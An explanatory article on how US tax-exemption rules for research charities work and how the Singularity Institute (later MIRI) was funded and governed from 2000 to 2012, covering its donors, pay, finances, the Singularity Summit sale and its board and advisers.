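# How early AI safety organisations were funded and governed: tax-exempt status, donors and advisory boards

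## What a tax-exempt research charity is and who controls it

The first organisations devoted to the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) were small non-profits and university institutes. The Singularity Institute opened in the United States in 2000. Institutes at Oxford and Cambridge followed, then the Future of Life Institute, and in 2015 OpenAI, which began as a charity and later came to control a company. All were concerned with machines that might one day match or exceed human intelligence, and with how to keep them from doing great harm. They relied mainly on gifts from a few wealthy people, and in the American organisations a small number of directors held the legal power. Who can correct such an organisation when it goes wrong depends largely on where its money comes from and who can dismiss its managers. The early arrangements lasted, so choices founders made on very small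 budgets later governed far larger sums.

Most of the American organisations were non-profit corporations exempt from federal income tax under section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code. A non-profit corporation is formed under state law, which does not by itself exempt it from federal tax. To become exempt, it must meet the Code's own requirements and, in some cases, apply to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) (Congressional Research Service, 2015). State and federal rules both commonly forbid a non-profit to pay out its earnings to insiders.

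### The tests in section 501(c)(3)

The detailed rules are in a federal regulation, the IRS's *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2019). An organisation has to pass an organisational test, which concerns its founding documents, and an operational test, which concerns its conduct.

The IRS applies the organisational test to a body's articles, meaning the charter or trust deed that created it. The articles must limit the body's purposes to exempt ones: religious, charitable, scientific, literary or educational work, testing for public safety, or preventing cruelty to children or animals. They must not empower it to do much else. They must also permanently dedicate its assets to exempt purposes, so that if it dissolves, its property passes to another exempt use or to a government and never to members or shareholders. A body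 whose charter allows it to run a manufacturing business fails the test, even if it has never made anything. The body must be a corporation, association, fund or foundation, so an individual cannot qualify, according to the IRS's *Organizational test*.

The operational test is less strict than the statute's word "exclusively". An organisation passes if it engages primarily in activities that serve its exempt purposes and only an insubstantial part of its activities does not. It may run a business if the business furthers those purposes.

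Two prohibitions protect the public's interest in a charity's money. Net earnings may not "inure" (flow) to private shareholders or individuals, and the organisation must show that it does not operate for the benefit of private interests such as its creator or the creator's family. The IRS illustrates the second rule with an art museum that exhibits unknown local artists, sells their work and gives them 90% of the price. The museum's trustees are unrelated to the artists and its exhibitions promote the arts, but it still fails the test because its main activity gives substantial sums to individual artists. Charities can and do pay salaries, but they may not pay insiders more than their work or property is worth.

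A 501(c)(3) organisation may not take part in a campaign for or against a candidate for public office. It may lobby, meaning that it may press legislators or the public to support or oppose legislation, but not as a substantial part of its activities. A charity that prefers a numerical limit can elect one under section 501(h), which sets ceilings on lobbying expenditure. A group that believes a danger calls for new law may face a further restriction. If its main objective can be attained only through legislation, and it campaigns for that objective instead of publishing non-partisan analysis, it becomes an "action organization" and loses its claim to 501(c)(3) status. It may then qualify as a social welfare organisation under section 501(c)(4).

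A research organisation can qualify for tax exemption on charitable, educational or scientific grounds. The regulation's definition of "charitable" includes the advancement of education or science. "Educational" covers instructing the public on subjects useful to the individual and beneficial to the community. An educational body may argue for a position if it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion, but it does not qualify if it mainly presents unsupported opinion. "Scientific" covers research in the public interest. According to the Nonprofit Law Blog's *Starting a Nonprofit*, which lawyers write for charities, there is little guidance on the meaning of "scientific", and the test is whether the work is scientific, is research, and serves the public.

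The IRS defines research in the public interest fairly broadly. Research qualifies if the organisation makes the results available to everyone on equal terms, does the work for a government, or directs the work toward benefiting the public. Publishing the research in a treatise, thesis or trade journal can be enough to meet the last of these conditions. The exclusions are aimed at commerce. Routine product testing does not count as scientific research, and an organisation does not qualify as scientific if it works only for its own non-charitable creators, or if it keeps control of more than an insubstantial part of its patents, processes or formulae and does not make them available to the public. None of these rules concerns the quality of the research. An institute with no laboratory, no university affiliation and a subject that most computer scientists thought remote could qualify by writing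 papers and posting them for anyone to read.

### Form 1023 and what approval brings

An organisation applies to the IRS for recognition as tax-exempt on Form 1023. It includes a detailed statement of its proposed activities, which matters because a new charity has little past conduct for the IRS to examine. The applicant bears the burden of proof, and the IRS may refuse recognition if even one requirement is not met. The organisation also uses the form to request a ruling on whether it is a public charity or a private foundation.

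If the IRS agrees, it issues a determination letter. The charity then pays no federal income tax on the gifts it receives or on most of its other income, though profits from an unrelated business remain taxable. Donors can normally deduct their gifts from their taxable income. How much they can deduct depends partly on the second ruling. In a manual on public charities archived in 2009, the IRS gave the general limits since the Tax Reform Act of 1969 as 50% of an individual's income for gifts to public charities and 30% for gifts elsewhere. The recipient's classification therefore matters to a rich person who wants to give away a large share of a year's income.

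The letter also protects donors, who may rely on it until the IRS gives public notice of a change, unless they caused the loss of status or knew it was coming. A large donor can worry about causing such a loss, since one big gift may move a charity out of the public category. Under the regulation on public support (IRS, 2014), the donor can ask the charity for a signed statement, with five years of financial data, that the gift will not have this effect. The charity's founders and managers cannot rely on such a statement for their own gifts.

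When the IRS approves an organisation's tax-exempt status, it judges the organisation's purpose and structure at that time, not how well it does its work. The IRS can revoke approval after an examination, or if the application omitted or misstated something material.

### Public charity, private foundation and the support test

Every 501(c)(3) organisation is a private foundation unless it fits one of the exceptions in the Code. Private foundations usually get their money from one person, family or company. They owe excise taxes that public charities do not, including a tax on net investment income and penalties for holding too much of a business. They also face stricter rules on self-dealing (transactions with insiders) and on spending, and file a separate annual return, Form 990-PF.

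A charity that relies on donations avoids these rules by showing broad support, which is calculated as a fraction. The IRS's *Implementation of Form 990* (2011), a set of final regulations, states the aim as ensuring that a small number of large donors do not fund the organisation.

**Public support percentage = countable public support ÷ total support over the measuring period × 100**

The test covers the five years ending with the year being tested. Total support, the denominator, includes gifts, grants, membership fees and investment income, but not capital gains or income from the charity's own exempt work, such as admission fees. Countable public support, the numerator, includes each donor's gifts only up to 2% of total support. A husband and wife count as one donor, as do certain other related people and the companies they control. Government grants count in full, as do grants from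 other publicly supported charities unless a donor earmarked the money for the final recipient. In that case, the 2% cap applies as though the donor had given the money directly, which stops rich donors from avoiding the cap by giving through another charity.

A charity passes the public support test if at least one third of its support counts as public. Suppose a charity receives $1 million over five years, so it can count at most $20,000 from any single donor. One donor gives $600,000, and many small donors give the other $400,000, each staying within the cap. The charity can count $20,000 from the large donor and all of the small gifts, for a total of $420,000, or 42%. The table shows the results when the same $1 million comes from different donors.

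| Source of the $1 million | Countable public support | Percentage | One-third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One donor gives $600,000, small donors $400,000 | $20,000 + $400,000 = $420,000 | 42% | Pass |
| One donor gives $900,000, small donors $100,000 | $20,000 + $100,000 = $120,000 | 12% | Fail |
| Ten unrelated donors give $100,000 each | 10 × $20,000 = $200,000 | 20% | Fail |

The charity in the last row fails even though no donor gives more than a tenth of its money, while a charity that gets 60% from one man passes. The fraction is higher when more of the money comes from many small donors. As long as small donors supply the rest, one person can provide up to about $686,000 of the million without changing the result, and the calculation doesn't prevent that person from sitting on the board. For a charity with one dominant patron, a fundraising drive that draws many modest gifts therefore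 raises the fraction as well as bringing in cash.

A charity may leave a contribution out of both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction as an "unusual grant" if it is unusual in size, comes from a disinterested party attracted by the charity's public character, and would endanger the charity's status. If a charity received $1 million, including a $900,000 bequest from a stranger that met these conditions, the calculation could use only the remaining $100,000. In 2011 the IRS declined to treat large grants more leniently just because the donor pays them over several years.

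A charity whose public support falls below one third can still qualify under the facts-and-circumstances test if that support is at least 10%, so the charity in the table with 12% may still qualify. It must maintain a genuine programme for attracting new public or government support, though the IRS accepts that a young organisation may begin with the people most likely to provide seed money. The IRS then considers several factors together. A higher percentage of public support helps, as does having many donors instead of one family, or regularly publishing scholarly work that universities or the public widely use. A governing body that represents the public more than the donors also helps, and one made up of experts in the field can count as representative. In the IRS's own examples, a city art museum with 25% public support qualifies on these grounds, but a garden open to the public with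 5% does not, because it is below the 10% minimum.

One of these softer factors is whether people with special knowledge take part in the organisation's programmes. Well-known scientists who give their time can therefore help a charity keep its public status, even if they have no power over it.

A charity that qualifies as a public charity by either route in one year keeps that status for the next year too. If it fails both routes two years in a row, it becomes a private foundation. At first, it is treated as one only for the investment tax, the termination rules and the annual return, but from the third year it is treated as one for every purpose.

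The rules for new charities were stricter in 2001, when the Singularity Institute was starting out, than they are now. A new charity had no record of support, so it asked for an advance ruling that the IRS would treat it as a public charity for its first five tax years. In return it signed Form 872-C, which let the IRS collect tax on its investment income for those years if it turned out not to qualify. After the five years, the charity submitted its support figures and the IRS made a final decision. For established charities, the IRS added up support over the four years before the one being tested. Temporary regulations in September 2008 ended advance rulings and introduced a five-year window for measuring support, and the final rules of 2011 confirmed both changes. A new charity now only has to show, on Form 1023, that it can reasonably expect enough public support. If the IRS accepts this,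 its published answers to applicants say that the organisation remains a public charity for five years whatever its support figures turn out to be. The old threat of back tax was probably mild for small charities with little invested, but the advance ruling process did mean that someone at the IRS looked at their donor figures after five years.

The cap used to be lower. In a 1966 ruling, the IRS counted each donor's contributions only up to 1% of total support, reasoning that the money should come from a wide segment of the public.

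### What the annual return shows

Exempt organisations report to the IRS every year, and the public may read the return. According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in the news organisation ProPublica's database of non-profits, a charity files the full Form 990 once its revenue reaches $200,000 or its assets reach $500,000. Smaller ones can file the shorter 990-EZ. Those with less than $50,000 in revenue only send an electronic postcard, so a very young organisation may leave almost no financial record.

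MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, the 2024 filing of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (called the Singularity Institute until 2013), shows how detailed the full form is. The institute took in $1.53 million that year and spent $6.51 million. It had five voting directors, three of them independent, and paid Eliezer Yudkowsky, its chair and head researcher, $599,970. Like every filer, it also had to state whether any officers or directors had family or business ties to one another, whether it had lent money to insiders or done business with them, and whether it had discovered a "significant diversion" of its assets, the form's term for theft and misuse.

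Much of this dates from the redesigned form that the IRS released in December 2007, the first significant revision since 1979. Larger organisations began using it for the 2008 tax year. The governance part covers whether the charity has a written conflict-of-interest policy, protection for whistleblowers and independent review of its chief executive's pay. According to a note on the form, the tax code does not require such policies, so a charity can answer "No" to all of these questions and remain exempt.

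The largest gap in a charity's public return concerns its donors. A charity lists its big contributors on Schedule B, which goes to the IRS, but a public charity, unlike a private foundation, may remove their names and addresses before giving anyone else a copy. MIRI's public return for 2024 therefore shows that it received $595,907 in contributions, but not who gave them. An outsider can infer from a low public support percentage, reported on Schedule A, that a few people are paying for most of the work. Their names have to come from elsewhere, usually from the charity's own lists of thanks or from a donor who announces a gift. The return is also slow to appear. MIRI signed its 2024 form in November 2025, more than ten months after the year ended.

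### Directors and advisers

A non-profit corporation has no owners. Its board of directors, whom some charities call trustees, holds legal control. The directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, approve the budget and can change the organisation's course. They also choose their own successors, unless the bylaws give members or some other party a vote. State law imposes two main duties on directors. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and act as a reasonably prudent person would in their position, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the corporation's interests before their own. State attorneys general are mainly responsible for enforcing these duties, since there are no shareholders who could sue.

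Donating to a charity does not give a donor a vote in how it is run. Donors can still influence the charity by withholding their next gift or attaching conditions to it. If one donor provides most of the money, this influence may matter more than anything in the bylaws.

Federal tax law also applies when an insider takes more from a charity than he gives in return. Section 4958 of the Code puts an excise tax on the people involved, and the IRS must then decide whether the charity keeps its exemption. That decision can depend on what the directors did, as it does in two of the IRS's examples. In one, a founder who is also chief executive spends large sums of the charity's money on personal expenses. The board never approved this, but some of its members knew, and it neither dismissed him nor sought repayment. The charity loses its exemption, although its educational programmes were real and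 had continued throughout.

In the other example, a board approves the sale of a building without checking the price, and the buyer is a company whose voting stock belongs to the chief executive. The directors later discover that the company paid too little. They remove the chief executive, hire lawyers to recover the difference, and adopt a conflict-of-interest policy and new procedures for reviewing contracts. The charity keeps its exemption, largely because the directors did all this before the IRS opened an examination. Correction that begins only after the IRS has found the problem is never enough by itself.

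An advisory board has no formal part in governing the charity. In that role, its members cannot vote or remove anyone, have no right to see the accounts, and have no duty to look for problems. An adviser who is also a director has a director's duties, and one who signs a consulting contract owes what the contract specifies, but the advisory title adds no duties in either case. An advisory board can still be very useful to the organisation, because a list of eminent names suggests to donors that someone qualified is overseeing its work.

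The IRS describes an organisation whose sole activity is teaching a programme that its president developed. It has an advisory panel of academics and professionals interested in the subject. A company owned by the president holds all the rights to the programme, sets the tuition fees, supplies the trainers and collects royalties. The IRS concludes that the organisation operates for the benefit of the president and his company, so it is not tax-exempt, even if the royalties are reasonable. The IRS mentions the advisory panel in the facts of the case but does not use it in its reasoning.

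## The Singularity Institute from 2000 to 2012: tax exemption and donors

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence opened in Atlanta, Georgia, in July 2000. Its founders were Eliezer Yudkowsky, a 20-year-old who wrote about machine intelligence, Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Atkins (then Stoeckel). Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins had met on the Extropy chat list, an online forum for people who expected technology to transform human life. The "singularity" in the name is a hypothetical point at which machines overtake human intelligence and go on to improve themselves. Yudkowsky wanted to bring it about, and in January 2000 he had published "The Plan to Singularity". By September, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he had declared large parts of the plan obsolete because the institute now existed and his strategy had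 changed.

The institute's description of itself, which Rice quotes, gave 27 July as the date of incorporation, while *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of a Wikipedia article, gives 22 July. The institute is the more reliable source for this date. It incorporated under Georgia's non-profit code and has kept its legal domicile there. MIRI's *Form 990* (2025) still lists Georgia, although the office is in San Francisco.

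After the IRS recognised the institute, Yudkowsky (2001) told a mailing list on 8 April 2001, in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, that it was now a public charity and was accepting tax-deductible donations by cheque or PayPal. This was presumably an advance ruling, and the IRS would check the institute's donors after five tax years. If 2000 counted as the first year, the period ended with 2004, a year before the institute found its first very rich outside donor.

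### Building an AI as a charitable purpose

A charity has to state its main exempt purpose on its annual return. From 2000 to 2006 the institute gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are designed to be benevolent. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a notice he sent to the Foresight Institute, a Californian nanotechnology organisation, Yudkowsky wrote that the long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity". The institute would design, develop and teach a "seed AI", a program able to understand and rewrite itself, which would become the first AI to surpass human beings.

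Charity law has no specific category for the institute's plan, but much of it fits well enough under scientific research in the public interest. Work on a technology that does not yet exist is research, and the institute quickly published "General Intelligence and Seed AI" in May 2001, Yudkowsky's book-length *Creating Friendly AI* in June, and a draft chapter on the structure of general intelligence in April 2002. The institute could also plausibly claim to be educational, since it was trying to persuade other AI projects to take AI safety seriously.

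The ban on private profit also helped the institute's case. A company that built a self-improving AI would owe the gains to its shareholders, whereas the institute could not have distributed them. However, the few people on its board would have had legal control of the AI. The exemption rules were not written for an asset that might give the people controlling it great power but no money.

Secrecy is harder to reconcile with the exemption, because the rules limit which processes and formulae a scientific charity may keep to itself. People who believe that a carelessly built AI could be catastrophic have a reason to withhold them. In 2011, readers argued about this in the comments on Brandon Reinhart's *SIAI—An Examination*, a study of the institute's finances published that year. One objected that a group working in secret would lose outside criticism, and feared a flawed "Friendly" AI more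 than an ordinary one. Others answered that publishing a design would hand it to people who took fewer precautions. A defender of openness replied that sharing work is how well-meaning groups recognise and help one another. Both sides claimed to know what served the public, and the tax rules are based on the assumption that publication usually does.

The IRS never had to settle the matter, because the institute did not come close to building such a system. In July 2001 it began Flare, an open-source programming language meant for AI work, and dropped it within about two years. According to the Wikipedia article copied in *Yudkowsky*, the institute had concluded that a new language would not make up for its ignorance of the underlying theory. In 2008 it supported the launch of OpenCog, another open-source AI project, under Ben Goertzel, then the institute's director of research. The institute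 mostly produced papers, essays, talks and conferences, which are ordinary work for an educational charity.

The institute's statement of purpose gradually moved in the same direction. Rice records that in 2007 the purpose became to develop "safe, stable, and self-modifying" artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. From 2010 to 2012 the institute said that it would develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, foster a community of researchers, and otherwise "improve the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances". The later version is easier to defend as charitable, but it could justify almost any project connected with the future, so donors had fewer specific commitments to hold the directors to.

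### The founders' money and the first donors

The institute at first described itself as funded only by individuals. Brian Atkins, as the entrepreneur among the founders, was probably an important early source of money. Beyond the founders, the donors were mostly futurists and transhumanists (people who favour using technology to extend human abilities), many of whom knew the institute only online. Its funding reportedly doubled every year up to 2002, but from a very low base. A "Fellowship Challenge Grant" that ran from July to October 2004 raised $35,000, and the institute ended the year with about $32,450.

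The institute also began to organise its fundraising in 2004. In March it hired Tyler Emerson as executive director. He was its second full-time employee, after Yudkowsky, and his stated specialities included "relationship fundraising". A supporter, Michael Roy Ames, set up a Canadian branch, SIAI-CA, because the institute's tax exemption in the United States did not reduce Canadian donors' taxes. The Canada Revenue Agency recognised the branch as a charitable organisation, so Canadians could get tax relief on their gifts. *Yudkowsky*, the copied Wikipedia article, is weak evidence for the details, but a second charity in another country fits an organisation whose supporters had gathered on mailing lists rather than in one city.

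In February 2005 Emerson and Yudkowsky moved the institute from Atlanta to Silicon Valley, where more of its donors lived and it already had dozens of supporters. They found a much larger donor before the end of the year.

### Peter Thiel and the gifts of 2005 to 2007

Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist who had co-founded PayPal, matched donations to the institute dollar for dollar, up to $100,000, from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006. The drive reached that limit and raised about $200,000 in total, more than five times as much as the 2004 campaign. Thiel joined the institute's advisory board on 13 February, six days before the drive ended.

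Reinhart found that in 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. Their combined $323,000 was most of what the institute received in donations that year. Reinhart identified them from the institute's 2009 tax return, which listed major gifts from several earlier years, but he had to ask the institute about Thiel's 2006 gift.

Because of the 2% cap in the public support test, a gift of $125,000 counts in full only if total support is at least $6.25 million. The institute's contributions were far lower, at about $2.4 million even in the three years from 2010 to 2012. If its total support over the years that included Thiel's drive and his 2007 gift had been $1 million, it could have counted only $20,000 of the $225,000 he gave. Giving through the Thiel Foundation would not have helped, because grants from a private foundation fall under the same cap.

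The matching drive helped with this, since nearly all of the modest gifts it drew from other people would have counted. A donor who promises to match gifts also makes his own contribution depend on whether others are interested. This is a weaker test of their interest if he intends to give the money anyway, as some donors may.

Thiel remained one of the institute's largest supporters. By about 2024 it had received gifts from 4,488 donors since its founding, according to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*, but only ten had given $500,000 or more. Three of these had begun giving before 2013: Thiel's foundation, Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans.

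### How the institute paid Yudkowsky

In its first years the institute's main expense was paying Yudkowsky for his work. From 2002 to 2005 it reported these payments as grants for research on artificial intelligence. It stated on its tax returns that no public funds went into the grants, because he was also an officer. "Public funds" could mean government money. If it meant gifts from the public, the grants must have come from insiders, most likely the founders.

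Yudkowsky had founded the institute that was paying him, and the research programme was his own, whereas a grant usually suggests that an organisation has chosen a researcher from several applicants. A founder can lawfully receive fair pay as a grant or a salary, but a salary is easier to compare with what other people earn. From 2006 the institute reported his pay, and that of its other key officers, as salary.

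Officers' pay rose sharply in 2006, the year Thiel's drive ended, and then fell steadily as the institute put more money into programmes. Yudkowsky's salary rose by 20% in 2008. The 2009 tax return listed it as about $95,000, which readers noticed in 2011. Yudkowsky explained that the payroll company had paid him for January 2010 a month early, and that his salary had stayed roughly constant from 2008 to 2010. If the $95,000 covered thirteen months, he earned about $88,000 a year. Michael Vassar, who became president in 2009, earned about $52,000.

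Reinhart thought Yudkowsky's pay was reasonable, since a software developer could earn more in private industry. He had expected about $70,000. His comparison shows that the salary was not extravagant for the region, but it does not establish that the research was worth the money. Reinhart also asked the institute to tell donors more about what Yudkowsky and the other researchers were working on.

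### Reinhart's reading of the returns

Reinhart had no connection with the institute and had never given it money. He read Less Wrong, the community blog on reasoning that Yudkowsky started in 2009, and wanted to know whether the institute deserved a donation. He downloaded its returns for 2002 to 2009, typed the figures into a spreadsheet and published what he found, correcting it as people pointed out mistakes. The institute had filed the short form for 2002 to 2004 and again for 2008, so he had less detail for those years.

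Reinhart found two errors in the filings. The balance for 2004 was off by less than $5. The balance at the end of 2005 should have carried over as $165,284, but the next return opened with $95,105. The $70,179 difference was close to the $72,000 that the institute had reported elsewhere as its 2005 programme costs, so Reinhart concluded that it had left those expenses out of the balance and that no money was missing. His explanation is probably right, but an error equal to most of the institute's remaining cash had stood in a public document for about five years before a volunteer explained it. The earliest outside accountant's report that MIRI lists is a review of the accounts for 2012.

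The institute had run a surplus in every year except 2008, when it spent some of what it had raised in 2007. Reinhart was more worried about its reserves, which would not have covered a year's costs. He learned from the returns that "Peter Thiel and several other big donors" supplied most of the revenue. He had assumed that small gifts from enthusiasts paid for most of the work. He recommended that the institute save more, seek a broader base of supporters, move somewhere cheaper and describe its programme costs in more detail.

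In the end he decided to give more than he had first pledged. He openly admitted his sympathy for the institute, and some of his information came from conversations with its staff, so readers should allow for both. But his figures come from the institute's tax returns, and a supporter would not have wished for his finding about large donors.

Digital records give fuller totals from 2010. The figures below are from ProPublica. The institute also had a few hundred dollars of investment income in 2012.

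| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $756,002 | $664,211 | $1,006,055 |
| Programme income | $158,891 | $282,134 | $295,086 |
| Sales of assets | $0 | $0 | $332,324 |
| **Total revenue** | **$914,898** | **$946,356** | **$1,633,946** |
| **Total spending** | **$644,669** | **$955,744** | **$1,314,099** |
| Surplus or deficit | $270,229 | −$9,388 | $319,847 |
| Net assets at year end | $439,831 | $430,443 | $752,290 |

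The institute's spending doubled in two years, and its reserves did not keep up. At the end of 2010, they could cover about eight months of spending at that year's rate. In 2011, contributions fell 12% and costs rose 48%, and by the end of that year the reserves could cover about five and a half months at the new rate.

Large donors continued to organise the institute's appeals. From 21 December 2010 to 20 January 2011, Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype, and Edwin Evans, an entrepreneur, offered to match gifts up to $125,000. If other donors had given that amount, the drive would have raised $250,000, equal to a third of all contributions in 2010. In late December 2011, an end-of-year drive had raised only 20% of its $100,000 goal, judging by the title of a Less Wrong post.

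The institute also sought small donors. In the comments on Reinhart's study, staff member Louie Helm asked readers to give through the institute's Facebook page, where their friends could see the gift. The page had raised $9,606.01, one-thirteenth of Thiel's 2007 gift, and ranked about 350th among the causes on Facebook.

### The Singularity Summit

The institute had one substantial source of income besides donations, its annual conference. It held the first Singularity Summit with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. Summits followed every year to 2012, in New York or the San Francisco Bay Area. They regularly drew more than 800 people, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*. Speakers included Thiel, Kurzweil, the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the AI researcher Peter Norvig.

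The Summit placed a small organisation alongside well-known scientists. Newspapers and magazines that would not have covered a paper about Friendly AI covered the conference, and many more people watched the talks online. It also brought together hundreds of people interested in the institute's subject, some of them rich. Reinhart expected this to bring in donors, and argued that their gifts cost the institute nothing once the conference paid for itself. He had no figures for how many people gave because they had attended, and he acknowledged that the benefits of a conference are hard to measure.

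The Summit did not always cover its costs. The 2007 event cost $101,577 to run, and admission was free until 2008, when the institute began to charge for registration and take sponsors. Revenue then kept pace with rising costs, and in 2010 the conference made a surplus, to Reinhart's surprise. All of the institute's programme income at that time came from the Summit, so the second line of the table roughly shows the Summit's revenue before costs. In 2011 this was 30% of the institute's revenue. Contributions fell that year, and total revenue would have dropped sharply if programme income had not risen by $123,000, although the larger conference also cost more to run.

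Conference fees had the advantage over gifts of not depending on the goodwill of a few people. But they did not raise the public support fraction unless attendees later donated.

On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Summit. Singularity University was a Silicon Valley organisation that ran courses on fast-changing technologies, and Kurzweil was its co-founder and chancellor. It also acquired the Singularity Institute's brand and the web address singularity.org, so the institute had to find a new name. Singularity University planned to widen the conference to subjects such as energy, medicine and entrepreneurship, and the institute was to remain a co-producer in some later years.

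Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the institute's executive director in November 2011, presented the sale as part of a change of direction. He wrote in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that the institute had "largely focused on movement-building" for twelve years and now had enough supporters to find and hire researchers. He called this "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". Most of the money from the sale would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team" and could not be spent on daily operations. MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) reported that Amy Willey, who had organised the last three summits, had left the staff.

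Neither party announced the price of the Summit. The institute's returns include gains from asset sales of $332,324 in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013, a total of $698,130, but the figures in ProPublica do not identify what it sold. The 2012 figure is probably the sale of the Summit or the first payment for it, since the institute had little else of that value to sell. The institute had reported no asset sales in 2010 or 2011, and its programme income fell from $295,086 in 2012 to $1,203 in 2013, when the Summit was gone. The line for asset sales shows a loss of $129,329 in 2014, when the institute was selling other assets, so it covers net gains and losses on any kind of asset. The 2013 figure could be a second payment, or a gain on donated property such as shares.

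If the 2012 gain of $332,324 came from the Summit, the institute's finances that year were weaker than they look. Without the gain, the surplus of $319,847 becomes a deficit of $12,477, the second in a row. Setting the gain aside for the research team would also have left about $420,000 for everything else, less than four months of spending at the 2012 rate.

The lack of a published price also matters because Kurzweil had ties to both sides of the sale. He helped found the Summit, joined the institute's advisory board in 2004 and was chancellor of the buyer. He had no vote on the institute's side, and both organisations had sensible reasons for the sale. But donors could not tell whether the institute had been well paid for its best-known asset, because they had nothing to compare the figures with.

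### Directors and large donors

The institute's board changed a good deal over these years. A commenter familiar with its affairs wrote under Reinhart's study that by 2011 the board consisted of Yudkowsky, Vassar and three recent major donors, whom the commenter did not name. Two of the institute's leaders therefore sat on the board that supervised them, but the donors could outvote them three to two.

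One good argument for putting large donors on the board is that they have a reason to read the accounts and, as directors, can act on what they find. Other people in the institute's circle could criticise it, as Reinhart did, but they could not dismiss anyone. However, people who gave large sums to the Singularity Institute tended to do so because they already accepted Yudkowsky's view of the danger, so they were less likely than a sceptical outsider to ask whether his research was the right response to it. A donor on the board can also back up his vote by withholding his next gift. If the institute had ever needed to rely on the IRS's facts-and-circumstances test, a board with a majority of donors would have counted against it.

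Thiel was only an adviser and did not manage the institute, but he had influence because he could stop giving. Losing $125,000 a year would have deprived the institute of the equivalent of more than two months of its 2010 spending. Yudkowsky and his colleagues therefore had to keep a very small number of people convinced that the work was worth funding. A change in one man's interests could have forced them to dismiss staff even if the work was going well.

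The group of large donors had grown somewhat by the end of 2012. One man had matched gifts in 2005 and two in 2010. Eight people shared the cost of the $115,000 match in the winter of 2012: Evans, Zahra, Mihály Barasz, Alexei Andreev, Jeff Bone, Michael Blume, Guy Srinivasan and Kevin Fischer. This made the institute less dependent on any one donor, but few of the eight were strangers to it. Zahra had been one of the three large donors of 2007, and Evans had matched gifts in 2010.

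Barasz, who worked at Google, was also one of the institute's new research associates. In November 2012 he spent a week at its Berkeley office working with Yudkowsky and two others on a mathematical problem about Friendly AI. The Singularity Institute told its supporters that the team had achieved a significant result, which the participants estimated was worth one to three papers. The estimate may have been accurate, but the participants included the institute's founder and one of the donors paying for the appeal in the same newsletter.

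Some of these people were also in business together. In 2012 Vassar gave up the presidency to start MetaMed, a company that sold personalised medical research to wealthy clients. According to Rice, Tallinn was Vassar's partner in the company and Thiel invested $500,000. Vassar stayed on the institute's board. By 2014, the first year for which ProPublica names the directors, he served with Yudkowsky, Matthew Fallshaw and two of the donors behind the 2012 match, Evans as chairman and Fischer as treasurer.

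## The Singularity Institute's advisory board

The directors legally controlled the Singularity Institute, and by 2011 all five were apparently either its leaders or its donors. Most of the people an outsider would have recognised sat on a separate advisory board, which had no vote.

### The members

An April 2011 copy of Wikipedia's *Singularity Institute* lists four advisers: Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who ran his own institute at Oxford; Aubrey de Grey, a scientist who studied ageing; Christine Peterson, a co-founder of the Foresight Institute, the nanotechnology organisation; and Peter Thiel, the Singularity Institute's best-known donor. The article doesn't give the dates they joined, and it says the members "include" these four, so the board may have had others.

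Ray Kurzweil joined the advisory board in 2004. Peter Thiel followed on 13 February 2006, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which cites the institute's news page. Ben Goertzel became the institute's director of research in September 2007 and was calling himself an adviser by mid-2011. His biography from that time appears in *Ben Goertzel has/had a position (Advisor) at Singularity*, an entry in LittleSis, a database of ties between influential people. He probably took the title when his staff post ended.

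| Adviser | Background | Known date as adviser | Other ties to the institute and its circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Inventor and futurist | From 2004 | Possibly a director for a time; co-founder of the Summit |
| Peter Thiel | Technology investor | From 13 February 2006 | Large donor; co-sponsor and moderator of the 2006 Summit |
| Nick Bostrom | Philosopher | By April 2011 | Summit speaker; co-editor of a book with chapters by Yudkowsky |
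| Aubrey de Grey | Gerontologist | By April 2011 | Editorial adviser to the Foresight Institute |
| Christine Peterson | Nanotechnology and futures studies | By April 2011 | Summit speaker; co-founder of the Foresight Institute |
| Ben Goertzel | AI researcher | By mid-2011 | The institute's former director of research |

Goertzel was the only one of the six advisers whose main work was AI research, and he had recently been on the institute's staff. Bostrom could judge the institute's philosophical arguments, but the board had no computer scientist from outside the institute's circle who might have told the directors that the technical programme was unpromising.

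It is harder to establish whether Kurzweil was only an adviser or also a director, which would have given him a vote. The Wikipedia article calls him a director just before it lists the advisers, but its only source for this is an article called "I, Rodney Brooks, Am a Robot", not a tax return or a page of the institute's. In the same year, the commenter under Brandon Reinhart's study of the institute's finances described a board of Yudkowsky, Vassar and three recent major donors. Kurzweil, an adviser since 2004, was probably not one of those donors. He may have gone from adviser to director and left the board before 2011, in which case the Wikipedia article was out of date.

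### Whether anyone asked for advice

Luke Muehlhauser phoned the advisers after he became executive director in November 2011. In May 2012 he recalled that most of them were pleased to hear from him and told him, "Nobody from SingInst has ever asked me for advice before!"

One reason to believe this admission is that it was embarrassing and he made it publicly about an organisation he was running. But he was answering criticism of the institute by describing how much it had improved since he arrived, and past neglect made that improvement look larger. He had first come as an intern in April 2011, so he had no direct knowledge of what his predecessors had asked. He gave no names or numbers, and he said only "most", so the institute may have consulted an adviser or two. The quotation is presumably his summary of several calls rather than each adviser's exact words.

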